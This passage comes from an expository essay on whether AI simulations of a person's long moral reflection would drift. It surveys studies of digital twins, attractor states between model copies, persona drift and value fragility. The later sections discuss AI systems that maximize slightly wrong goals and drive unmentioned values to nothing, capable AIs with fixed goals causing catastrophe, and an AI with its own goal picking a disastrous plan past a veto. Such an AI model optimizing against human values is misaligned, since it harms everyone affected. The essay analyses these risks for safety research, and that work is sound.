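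Freivogel's starting points were random, so most pairs differed much more than a person and a good copy would. More similar starting points usually produced more similar endpoints. His sentences had no content and his simulated people had no access to new evidence, so the experiments concern inconsistency and don't show how well reflection corrects false beliefs. Freivogel expects realistic topics, which may contain more than a hundred sentences, to produce more ties and more possible endpoints.

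*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models people who meet one case at a time. A case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. For example, a person's principle might accept every case that differs from YYYN in at most one feature. If the person then meets NYYY, which differs in two, but intuitively wants to accept it, they can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, raise the limit or choose a new central case. Either NYYN or YYYY would work as the new central case, but a person who chooses NYYN will reject YYYY if it comes up later, even though they could have chosen it as the central case.

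Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people, using a process that guaranteed everyone would reach an equilibrium. When the ten started with different principles, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Even ten people with the same starting principle, the same intuitions and the same order of cases could diverge, because small choices like the one between NYYN and YYYY accumulated. They agreed more only when they also shared many habits, such as how they usually handled a conflict and which features they thought most important. The more intuitions they had, the more they diverged, since every conflict between an intuition and a principle forced another choice. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who could talk to each other would agree more often, but their model doesn't include conversation.

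### What counts as an error

If a person's reflection is *path-dependent*, its endpoint depends on accidents along the way, such as which of two books they read first. A simulation that reaches a different endpoint from the person's then isn't necessarily wrong, and it might only have to reach each endpoint as often as the person would.

This standard assumes there is one true process whose probabilities the simulation should match, but Carlsmith argues there may not be. Someone has to decide how long the idealized person thinks, what they read and in what order, and how they weigh simple principles against strong intuitions. Different decisions may lead to different values, and he finds no convincing way to single out the correct ones.

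One possible standard for judging mistakes in reflection is what the person would value if they had full information. But a mind that could hold all the facts would be so unlike the person that they might not recognize its values as theirs. The result could also depend on the order in which it learned the facts, and facts alone don't settle how to resolve a conflict between two basic values. Another standard is the procedure the person would choose today, but people are often undecided about how to reflect, and this standard would leave no way to criticize their present opinions about it. A third is the procedure they would choose after reflection. This is circular, and almost any process could pass the test, since even brainwashing can leave its victims grateful for it when it succeeds.

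If Carlsmith is right, the per-step error ε has no definite size until someone chooses the true step *F*. Two teams could accurately simulate the same person under different idealizations, and each would find that the other's simulation had drifted. This problem is most serious for basic values, because a change in them may be an error under one reasonable idealization and moral growth under another. A false belief, however, is an error under any idealization that includes learning the relevant facts, and an inconsistency is an error under any that requires consistency.

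Some endpoints are still unacceptable, because reasonable idealizations probably agree about a great deal. Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealized selves would devote themselves to eating as many bricks as possible. A tolerant standard could count a simulation as wrong only if it reaches values that no reasonable idealization of the person would produce. Deciding which idealizations are reasonable is itself a value judgment, which an AI would need before the reflection began. Carlsmith concludes that people have to create some of their values by choosing them, instead of discovering what an idealized self would choose. If so, an AI could show Mara several possible endpoints but couldn't determine by simulation which of them she ought to accept.

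### Philosophers who reflect

Experimenters can't rerun a real person's reflection, but they can give similar people the same problems in different orders. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman did this with professional philosophers and two comparison groups. One pair of problems came from the trolley cases, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it toward one person or by pushing one person in front of it. The order of the cases influenced the philosophers' verdicts about as much as those of the other groups. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium would go on to apply such principles to other cases.

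In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), the same researchers tested whether more thought would help. Besides trolley cases, they used a choice between two programs to fight a deadly disease, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. People tend to prefer the certain outcome if the description gives the number of lives saved, and the gamble if it gives the number of deaths, although the outcomes are the same. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers were as susceptible as other academics. This was also true of philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or already had a stable opinion about them.

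Later studies have been only slightly more encouraging. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases, but in some cases they did slightly better than the laypeople. In *On Second Thought* (2021), Markus Kneer and colleagues encouraged ordinary participants to think carefully about philosophical thought experiments. Across five studies, these participants gave much the same answers as people who were not encouraged to do so.

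Participants in all of these experiments reflected for minutes rather than years, and they couldn't discuss the cases with anyone. A philosopher who learned that the order of two examples had affected their answer might well change it. But the participants had little chance of discovering this on their own, because each saw the cases in only one order and the effect appeared only when the researchers compared groups.

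A simulation could make this comparison for a single person by having several copies consider the same arguments in different orders and then learn where their conclusions differed. This would suit *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which people also consider background theories from fields such as psychology. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a theory of framing effects that leads someone to trust a moral judgment less. The copies would know that the order had influenced at least one of their conclusions, but not which conclusion to keep. As with voting, the comparison would miss any bias that all the copies share.

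## Measurements on current language models

The only way to detect a bias that every copy shares is to compare the copies with the person they imitate. Researchers have done this for more than a thousand people at a time, using surveys and short experiments. Others have let language models work on their own output for dozens of steps to see how it changes. The comparisons give a rough estimate of the per-step error ε, and the long runs give some evidence about whether errors grow or fade.

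### Predicting a person's survey answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the measures, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

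The study's latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic. The model read what a participant had said about themselves and then answered as that person would. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict, and dropped survey questions that closely resembled something in the interview. On the remaining questions, these shares of answers matched the participant's own:

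| source of the answer | share that matched |
|---|---|
| random guess | 35% |
| the most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given only age, gender and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| a smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
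| the same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

A perfect copy of a person, answering on another day, should match the person's first answers about 79.5% of the time. A model can score higher without being a better copy, because it can leave out the person's inconsistency. If someone answers a yes/no question the same way 88% of the time, two of their own answers agree only 79% of the time, but a model that always gives their usual answer matches them 88% of the time. On such a question, a match rate of 73% means that the model gives the usual answer about 80% of the time.

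Much of the remaining error is stable across runs. Park and colleagues corrected the correlation between simulated and real answers for inconsistency in both sets of answers. The corrected correlation would have been 1 if the model's errors had been purely random, but it was 0.74 for questions with ordered answers and 0.82 for yes/no questions. Averaging many runs would therefore leave much of the error.

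The gap between 72.8% and 79.5% gives a crude estimate of 0.067 for ε as a probability. If the simulation gets an extra 6.7% of answers wrong, its chance of giving ten answers in a row without an extra error is about one half. This estimate is 67 times the ε of 0.001 in the earlier examples, although most wrong survey answers are harmless compared with the irreparable failures there, and later thought might correct some of them.

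Longer interviews would probably not close the gap. Deleting 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Training on other people's answers to the same questions helped more, but nobody could supply such answers for the late stages of a reflection.

The economic games, in which participants divided money or decided whether to trust and cooperate, come closest to testing how people act on their values. The interviews and surveys didn't help at all in predicting these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated choices were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice would have been off by 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 two weeks later. The simulated players favored whatever earned the most money too strongly.

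### Unfamiliar questions and new evidence

A *digital twin* is a language model given detailed information about one person so that it can answer for them. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset for building such twins, with answers from 2,058 Americans who each spent about 2.4 hours on 500 questions. In a first test, twins built from it were 72% accurate, which is 88% of the accuracy people achieved in reproducing their own answers.

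In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran 19 new studies, many with newly written questions, in which 1,784 of the same people took part. Accuracy measured how close a twin's answer was to the person's on the answer scale, so a twin that was one point off on a seven-point scale scored 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, the same model with no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629.

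The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures, and on average were closer to the uninformed model's answers than to those of the people they represented. This is the same pull toward a model's prior that comes to dominate the results of repeated steps in iterated learning, and it was already strong after one step. The twins also shared biases, such as trusting other people more than their human counterparts did and being more accepting of hiring by algorithm.

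These twins ran on GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but neither did better than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.23. Park and colleagues got more encouraging results with Claude Opus 5.5. Given both the interview and the survey answers, that model agreed with the person on 73% of questions and with an uninformed simulation on 64%.

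The newer model and the choice of questions may each explain some of the difference. The General Social Survey asks about familiar attitudes, and a person's other survey answers are a good guide to those. The new studies asked about less familiar situations, such as whether to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Unfamiliar questions keep coming up in reflection, so I expect the lower figures to be closer to what we would see in its later steps.

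The five psychology experiments tested how strongly simulated people react to changes in a situation, such as whether a person who caused harm had intended it. The five effects had a similar order of size in the simulations and among real participants, but the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large relative to the spread of answers. This is partly because simulated people differ too little from each other, and five experiments are a small sample. Still, a model that predicts someone's present opinions fairly well may overreact to new considerations, which include every argument in a long reflection.

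Answers to pairs of survey questions were also more strongly correlated in the simulations (0.21 on average) than among the participants (0.12). People often start to reflect because two of their opinions conflict, so a simulated person whose opinions fit together unusually well may find too little to reconsider.

All of these studies measured ordinary opinions that people gave within minutes. Views that someone has thought about for years might be easier to predict, because they change less, or harder, because they depend on reasoning that an interview doesn't record.

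### Text passed from model to model

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) tracks how toxic, positive, difficult and long texts are as they pass through a chain of language models. The first model received a text written by a person and rephrased it, took inspiration from it or continued it. The next model did the same with the result, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers started from 20 texts and repeated each chain five times.

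The test for attractors was a straight line fitted to predict a property's final value from its value in the original text. A slope of 1 would mean that differences between the original texts survived in full, and a slope of 0 would mean that every chain ended at the same value. By this measure, differences shrank for every model, task and property. For example, if a slope was 0.5 after 50 steps and differences shrank by the same factor at each step, *L* would be about 0.986 per step.

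The chains therefore moved toward attractors, and more strongly when the task gave the model more freedom. The pull was strongest when the model continued a text and weakest when it rephrased one. Reflection is more like continuing a text than rephrasing one, since each step has to add a new thought.

A single step predicted the outcome poorly. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at first, but after nine steps the Llama chains were much less toxic. The Llama models' texts also split into a more positive group and a less positive one, as they would if there were two attractors. These models are now old, and two of the more capable ones, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini, showed a weaker pull toward attractors than most of the others. The experiment measured only surface properties of the text, which can converge while the opinions in it stay different.

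### Conversations between copies

In 2025, Anthropic reported on conversations in which two instances of its model Claude Opus 4 talked to each other for 30 turns with no set topic. In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and most conversations ended in themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

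Even in automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions reached the attractor within 50 turns. When the two instances could end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns and usually didn't reach the spiritual stage. Stopping early would protect a simulated reflection in the same way, but it would also cut out most of the reflection.

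Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the effect to games of telephone with AI-generated images, which tend to end in caricature. It proposes that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies, so a small bias grows over the conversation until it reaches an extreme and stays there.

Conversations between instances of newer models end up on other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, reports "performativity" as the most common topic for Claude Opus 4.6 and the conversation itself as the most common for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, the most common topic was uncertainty, and 55% of its conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about themselves, according to *Section 7* of the same summary. Models from other companies show different patterns. In an example from *models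 have some pretty funny attractor states*, two instances of GPT-5.2 kept refining a career-planning template and asking each other for details that neither had.

The pattern also appears when the models have a subject to discuss. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one instance arguing for and one against. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for its topic. Debates between copies of the same model started close together and moved toward a region typical of that model. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's endpoints was greater than the spread of its own endpoints. This also happened when the instances had no side to defend.

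In debates between different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew its partners toward its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A panel of models from several companies might therefore end up reflecting in the style of its most influential member, which would reduce the benefit of combining models with different biases.

Long conversations can change models' stated beliefs as well as their style. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave models questionnaires about the nature of the world before and after 60-message conversations between copies. The answers shifted in consistent directions, and several of the six models tested this way reached the spiritual attractor. Models that had reached it gave the safest responses to harmful requests. A model can therefore do well on a safety test after reaching an attractor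 that is unrelated to the person whose values the simulation is meant to find.

### Slipping out of character

A model simulating a person has to keep playing a character, and *persona drift* is the gradual loss of that character during a conversation. Ko and Geiping cite work from 2024 in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. They also cite a 2026 study that found a direction in models' internal activity along which the models move away from their usual assistant character. This movement was especially common when users were vulnerable or the model reflected on itself. A simulated reflection would contain a great deal of such self-reflection.

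Where a drifting character ends up matters more than how quickly it drifts. Ko and Geiping describe other research in which simulated debaters tended to conform to the model's own social biases, whatever perspective the researchers had assigned them. If the same happened to a simulated Mara, the model's views on fairness would slowly replace hers.

A short instruction may leave most of a model's outlook unchanged from the start. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models the instruction "You are a philosopher" and found no effect on four broad beliefs, including whether the world is good and whether it is safe. On average, the models' answers described the world as less good and less safe than people's answers do. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B was within the human range on both beliefs, while the version with further training as an assistant was below it, which suggests that this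 training is a cause. Claude Opus 5, one of the newest models tested, was close to the human average. A two-hour interview gives a model far more information than one sentence does, but Park and colleagues tested their simulations on separate questions and not over a long conversation, so their results don't show whether the character would last.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Mistakes in a model's record of its own work can also make its later steps worse. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models long series of simple steps and inserted mistakes into the record of their earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*.

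Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, and every earlier mistake in the record adds 0.3 percentage points to that chance. Over 1,000 steps it will make about six mistakes on average, instead of the one it would make if earlier mistakes had no effect. This is the error recursion with *L* = 1.003, so self-conditioning amplifies errors.

Larger models also showed self-conditioning, but models trained to reason before answering did not. Most leading models now work this way and can complete much longer tasks than the models of 2025, so self-conditioning may have become a minor problem for simple, checkable steps. MAKER avoided it by showing each call only the current position in the puzzle and the previous move. The history of a reflection is harder to discard, because it includes the reasons for the person's present view.

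Reasoning at length can introduce errors. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *answer drift* for cases where a model reaches the correct answer partway through its reasoning but ends with a wrong one. In competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model was less accurate when it reasoned for longer. This could be because hard problems take longer, but among attempts of similar length, the wrong ones contained more repeated calculation and self-contradiction.

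The researchers reduced the problem by dividing each attempt wherever the model committed to an answer, then training the model with rewards for stretches that led to a correct answer and penalties for those that led to a wrong one. Average accuracy on four sets of problems rose from 55.7% to 59.5%, compared with 57% for a standard training method, and the model became better at recovering from wrong intermediate answers. The method also helped two models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. All of these models are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how often the best models drift.

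The training needs a known correct answer to tell good revisions from bad ones, and a question such as how Mara should divide her estate has none.

Outside feedback also helps in *Reflexion*, in which a model writes down why an attempt failed before trying again. *MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 100 difficult questions that required facts from several documents, GPT-3.5's score rose from 32% to 44% over five attempts, but its reflections often restated the original misconception or defended it with new errors. Replacing the single reflection with a debate between critics who had different styles of reasoning raised the score to 47%. The corrections depended on a signal that an attempt had failed.

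### How changes in values spread

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured something close to *L* for values. They had a model answer questions about one of 56 values, such as friendship or social power, after reading answers from five other agents. They pushed some of those agents toward extreme support or rejection of the value, and scored all the answers from 0 to 10. The *susceptibility* β is how many points the model's answer moves when the average of the answers it reads moves by one point.

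The average β ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, so most shifts faded as they passed from agent to agent. With a β of 0.56, a shift of 2 points shrinks to about 0.1 after five stages. However, β differed greatly between individual values. For one value it was 0.98, at which a shift of 2 points would still be about 1.8 after five stages and would take 34 stages to halve. Helpfulness and concern for others were relatively resistant to change, while preserving one's public image was among the most easily changed.

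When a shift fades, the model's answer moves back toward its usual one. This corrects errors, but it also erases real differences between people, as with Ana and Ben.

Shifts barely faded in a more realistic task. Liu and colleagues had three agents plan, draft and revise a piece of writing in sequence, and gave only the planner an instruction that favoured a particular value. For both values tested, the preference reached the final text almost as strong as it began. The later agents were continuing the previous agent's work, so they had little reason to return to their own views. Reflection that passes a summary from one day to the next may work more like this, in which case *L* would be close to 1, and both the person's values and the errors would persist. The five models in the main experiment are all older, and newer models may be more or less susceptible.

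### Stated values and actual advice

A simulated reflection might end with a list of values that don't govern what the simulated person would do. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked models which of ten basic values they would encourage when advising someone in a given situation. The models then wrote the advice, once immediately and once after reasoning in four steps. Another model judged which values the advice supported.

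The researchers scored the match between stated values and advice on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels would get about 0.3. On the same 500 situations, the results were:

| model | immediate advice | advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse for three models and slightly better for Gemini 3 Flash, the most recent of the four. GPT-4o often considered values such as achievement and power in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. Rewriting the finished advice to fit the stated values worked better than correcting the reasoning beforehand.

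When a model's advice conflicts with its stated values, either could be wrong, since the model might reason its way to better advice than those values would suggest. An AI that has to serve the outcome of a reflection would still have to decide which to follow. For example, a simulated Mara might say that need matters most but keep advising her friends to divide things equally.

### Comparing simulated and real reflection

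None of these studies compares a long simulated reflection with the same person's real one. A researcher could do this by asking volunteers a set of moral questions and having a model simulate a month of reflection for each of them. The volunteers would then spend a month studying and discussing the questions before answering again.

People match only 79.5% of their own survey answers after two weeks, so many answers would change without any reflection. The researcher would therefore need a control group that didn't study the questions, and would have to survey everyone several times to separate lasting changes from passing ones. The most informative test would be whether each simulation predicts its own person's changes better than a stranger's, because a model could otherwise do well just by knowing how people generally change when they study ethics.

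Such an experiment would measure the drift after a month but reveal little about the drift after a century. At first, drift that will level off looks much like drift that will keep growing, and people's own answers vary too much for a month-long study to distinguish the two.

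## How much error the target can tolerate

Even if researchers knew exactly how far a simulation would drift, they would still have to decide whether its result was good enough for an AI to act on. That depends on how much worse the world gets when the AI's values are slightly wrong. Halving an error in values might halve the loss or cut it to a quarter, but it might hardly help if the error has removed something essential.

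### From wrong values to lost value

Suppose an AI divides the world's resources between two goods, comfort and discovery. The person's considered values give each a weight of 0.5, but the simulation gives discovery a weight of *w*. If a share *s* of the resources goes to discovery, the AI tries to maximize

*s^w · (1 − s)^(1 − w)*

It does this by spending exactly the share *w* on discovery. By the person's own values, the result is worth 2√(*w*(1 − *w*)), where 1 is the best possible. The loss is 0.5% if *w* is 0.45 and 2% if *w* is 0.4. Doubling the error quadruples the loss because a smooth curve is nearly flat at its top.

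In other cases, the loss is proportional to the error. Suppose the AI has to settle thousands of separate, equally important questions, and each wrong answer wastes whatever depended on it. If it gets 5% of them wrong, the loss is 5%. A 5% chance that the simulated values are worthless also gives an expected loss of 5%.

Several values may also be essential, so that the value of the future is their product. If there are six and the AI achieves 95% of each, the future is worth 0.95^6, or about 74% of the maximum. If it achieves five of them perfectly and none of the sixth, the future is worth nothing.

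| size of error | smooth optimum | proportional loss | six values, all reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 5% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 2% | 10% | 47% |

A future can have both a smooth optimum and essential values. Comfort and discovery also multiply in the first example, yet a simulation that wrongly gave discovery a weight of 0.1 would still achieve 60% of the possible value. It would achieve 20% with a weight of 0.01 and none with a weight of 0. Misjudging how much a value matters can therefore do far less harm than leaving it out.

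### The dispute over fragile values

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with detailed, reliably inherited human values shapes it. For example, a mind with nearly all human values except boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had really done so. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three.

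Katja Grace questioned this argument in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). She pointed out that the usual examples leave out a value entirely, like a description of a face that omits the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces instead learns a model that is slightly wrong in many ways, but the faces it generates usually look right. Grace expected learned values to be similarly close to human values, and she doubted that every small departure would destroy everything.

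A commenter replied that a maximizer would look for bugs in its model of human morality and exploit them. The face analogy has the same weakness. A system that generates typical faces will mostly produce good ones, but a search for the image it rates as most face-like may find something that isn't a face.

Christiano gave a different reason for thinking that fragility matters less. In a reply to *What is paul-boxing?*, he argued that designers should give an indirect instruction, such as to do whatever people want, instead of describing values directly. This protects against a designer forgetting to list a value such as boredom, but a simulated person can still lose a value during the reflection, as in Armstrong's example of someone who drops either freedom or cultural preservation to become more consistent.

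Philosophical argument can remove boredom in this way. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill compares a world of varied, excellent lives with a world of the same size in which everyone lives an identical copy of the best of those lives. The varied world seems better to him, but two widely accepted principles together imply the opposite. The first is that a world improves if some lives get better and none get worse. The second is that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of lives at each level of wellbeing. By the first principle, raising every life in the varied world to the level of the best one improves that world. By the second, the improved world is as good as the world of copies, so the world of copies is better than the original varied world.

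A simulated person who found both principles slightly too convincing could end up endorsing a future much like the one Yudkowsky warned about, without deciding to give up variety. In MacAskill's alternative view, each further near-copy of an experience adds less value, and the total value of the copies has a limit. Suppose, for illustration, that *n* copies of one kind of experience are worth *n*/(*n* + 1,000). A million copies of one kind are then worth just under 1, while a thousand copies of each of a thousand kinds are worth 500. If this view is right, following the argument for copies would lose 99.8% of the value.

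### How narrow the target might be

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that even a free, rich and peaceful civilization could miss most of what it might have achieved. On their scale, extinction is worth 0 and a future that went exceptionally well is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the other two, and they call any future worth more than that "mostly great".

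Their essay, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, lists questions that a society could get badly wrong without noticing, including how many people there should be, what makes a life go well, how to treat digital minds, and who should own the resources of other star systems. Often no answer is safe on most reasonable moral views. For example, settling the galaxy is a catastrophe on some views, and leaving it empty is a catastrophe on others.

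If the value of the future is the product of such factors, it can be very low even when their average is high. *No Easy Eutopia* gives the example of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future is about 0.03, and only about one future in 1,300 is mostly great.

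This calculation is about societies that aren't seriously trying to find the best future. A simulated reflection would be a serious attempt, so its factors shouldn't be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model therefore shows how small the target is, but not how often a careful attempt would miss it. One reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay, suggested that well-intentioned people could leave these questions to a long reflection after building advanced AI. But if they simulated that reflection, its errors would affect the answers to all the questions.

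Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that few futures come close to the best. On views where value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society confined to our galaxy would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. The best use of each resource may also be far better than almost any other use. The curve then still has a top, but it may be so narrow that an error of 0.05 falls well outside it. Some views set an upper limit on value and count good and bad things separately. On one natural version, using as little as one part in 10^22 of all resources for bad things prevents a mostly great future.

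*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes the product model for leaving out futures worse than extinction, such as those that spread suffering wildlife across the universe, ignore the interests of digital minds or punish wrongdoers excessively. If such futures are possible, the loss from an error can exceed 100%. For example, a 90% chance of a future worth 1 and a 10% chance of one worth −5 have an expected value of 0.4. The same reply notes that with hundreds of factors, a typical future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best. With uniform factors, 67 are enough to bring the expected value below 10^−20, so the conclusion depends heavily on how finely someone divides up what matters and on whether the parts are independent.

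In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse cautioned that a world worth about a hundred-thousandth as much as the best possible one might still be wildly better than the present, with real joy and freedom. An error that loses 99% of the possible value may therefore be a disaster compared with the best possible future but acceptable compared with the present.

### How accurate each step must be

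Suppose the simulated weight of each value may end up at most 0.05 from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error recursion then gives the largest permitted per-step error:

| | errors all in one direction | independent, unbiased errors |
|---|---|---|
| *L* = 0.99, any horizon | 0.0005 | about 0.007 |
| *L* = 1, a million steps | 0.00000005 | about 0.00005 |
| *L* = 1.01, a thousand steps | about 0.00000002 | about 0.0000003 |

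The first column is 0.05 divided by the largest total that errors of size 1 could reach, which is 100 for *L* = 0.99 and a million for *L* = 1. The second column limits only the typical drift, so about a third of runs would still end more than 0.05 away. To keep 95% of runs within the limit, independent errors would have to be about half as large, or roughly 0.000026 with *L* = 1. With *L* = 1.01 and a million steps, the permitted ε would have more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point, so no achievable accuracy would be enough.

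The limit of 0.05 depends on how errors turn into losses. If people are willing to lose 5% of the possible value, the largest tolerable final error is 0.05 when loss is proportional to error, 0.156 for the smooth optimum in the earlier example, and only 0.0085 in each value when six values are multiplied together. The largest of these limits is about 18 times the smallest. Going from *L* = 0.99 to *L* = 1 over a million steps makes a 10,000-fold difference if the errors share a direction, so for small errors, whether reflection corrects itself matters much more than the shape of the loss curve.

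Losing a value altogether requires a separate calculation, because ε is then a probability. To have a 95% chance of keeping six essential values through a million steps, a simulation could have at most about a 1 in 117 million chance of losing each one per step. If a lost value had a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning at each later step, that limit would rise to about 1 in 116,000. A procedure that brings abandoned values back for reconsideration could therefore help as much as making the model a thousand times less likely to lose them.

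Current measurements are far too imprecise to check requirements like these. In Park and colleagues' economic games, the variation in people's own choices was about 400 times as large as an error of 0.0005, so researchers could detect such an error only by averaging a very large number of choices.

### Optimizing a slightly wrong target

A limit on the simulation's error at every possible outcome also limits what a maximizer can lose. Let *U* be the person's true values and *Û* the simulated ones, and suppose they never differ by more than δ. The best outcome is *a*, but the AI chooses *b* because *Û* rates it at least as high. Then

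*U(b) ≥ Û(b) − δ ≥ Û(a) − δ ≥ U(a) − 2δ*

If the simulation's rating of every outcome the AI could bring about is within δ = 0.05 of the rating idealized reflection would give, even a perfect maximizer loses at most 0.1. This condition is hard to meet because it includes outcomes nobody has imagined, and a powerful search would find any that the simulation greatly overrates.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses goals that omit something the designers care about. In its example, the designers of a content recommendation service care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward the system only for revenue and engagement. The four amounts compete for limited attention, so the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An equal division gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no amount can fall below zero,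 a system that maximizes revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. The score it maximizes rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true total falls from 20 to 14.1.

A system can exchange any remaining amount of a good its objective doesn't mention for a little more of one it does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimization converges, every unmentioned good ends at its minimum. They also proved that if gains in some goods can't make up for unlimited losses in others, and an unmentioned good can fall low enough, optimization eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level.

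The proof assumes that people always want more of every good, that all the goods compete for the same resources, and that the AI keeps pursuing one fixed goal as far as possible. It also assumes that the goal completely ignores at least one good. This last assumption holds if a simulated reflection has dropped a value, but not if it only gives the value less weight. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* judges the work interesting and novel but mentions doubts about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

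Capability makes the problem worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI with almost any fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network will fall over, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world. In their model, limiting the AI's capability by the right amount prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results.

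To make the goal safe without such limits, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In a simulated reflection, that information is everything the model has learned about the person and about people in general. Running the simulation longer can work out more of what this information implies, but it can't add information about the person that was missing from the data. Marklund and colleagues apply their result to goals that judge outcomes, not to training a model to imitate human actions. It therefore concerns the AI that maximizes the verdict rather than the simulated person.

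### Vetoes and advice

An AI could veto plans that the simulated person would condemn, rather than maximize the simulated values. Suppose people propose 100 plans, five of them disastrous, and the veto misses one in every 1,000 disastrous plans. The chance that a disastrous plan gets through is then about 0.5%. If the veto also rejects ten good plans by mistake, 85 good ones remain. The veto is much less useful if an AI generates a million plans with the same share of disasters. About 50 disastrous plans will then pass, and an AI with a goal of its own may prefer one of them.

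A veto therefore tolerates more error, as long as the plans don't come from a powerful search. But the AI then can't find anything better than what people propose. Rejecting every plan isn't safe either, because the world then continues as it is, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many moral views already regard the present as a catastrophe.

If the simulated values serve only as advice, people can act on part of it, see what happens and change course. Grace thinks the important comparison is between how quickly AI gains influence and how quickly people correct it. Suppose that each year flawed advice moves a society's priorities 0.004 further from where they should be, and people undo 10% of the accumulated shift. The shift levels off at 0.04. If people come to rely on the advice and undo only 5% a year, it levels off at 0.08. Grace notes that laws and social pressure already restrain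 corporations and other institutions whose aims differ from most people's, and she doubts that imperfectly aligned AI must be worse than those institutions.

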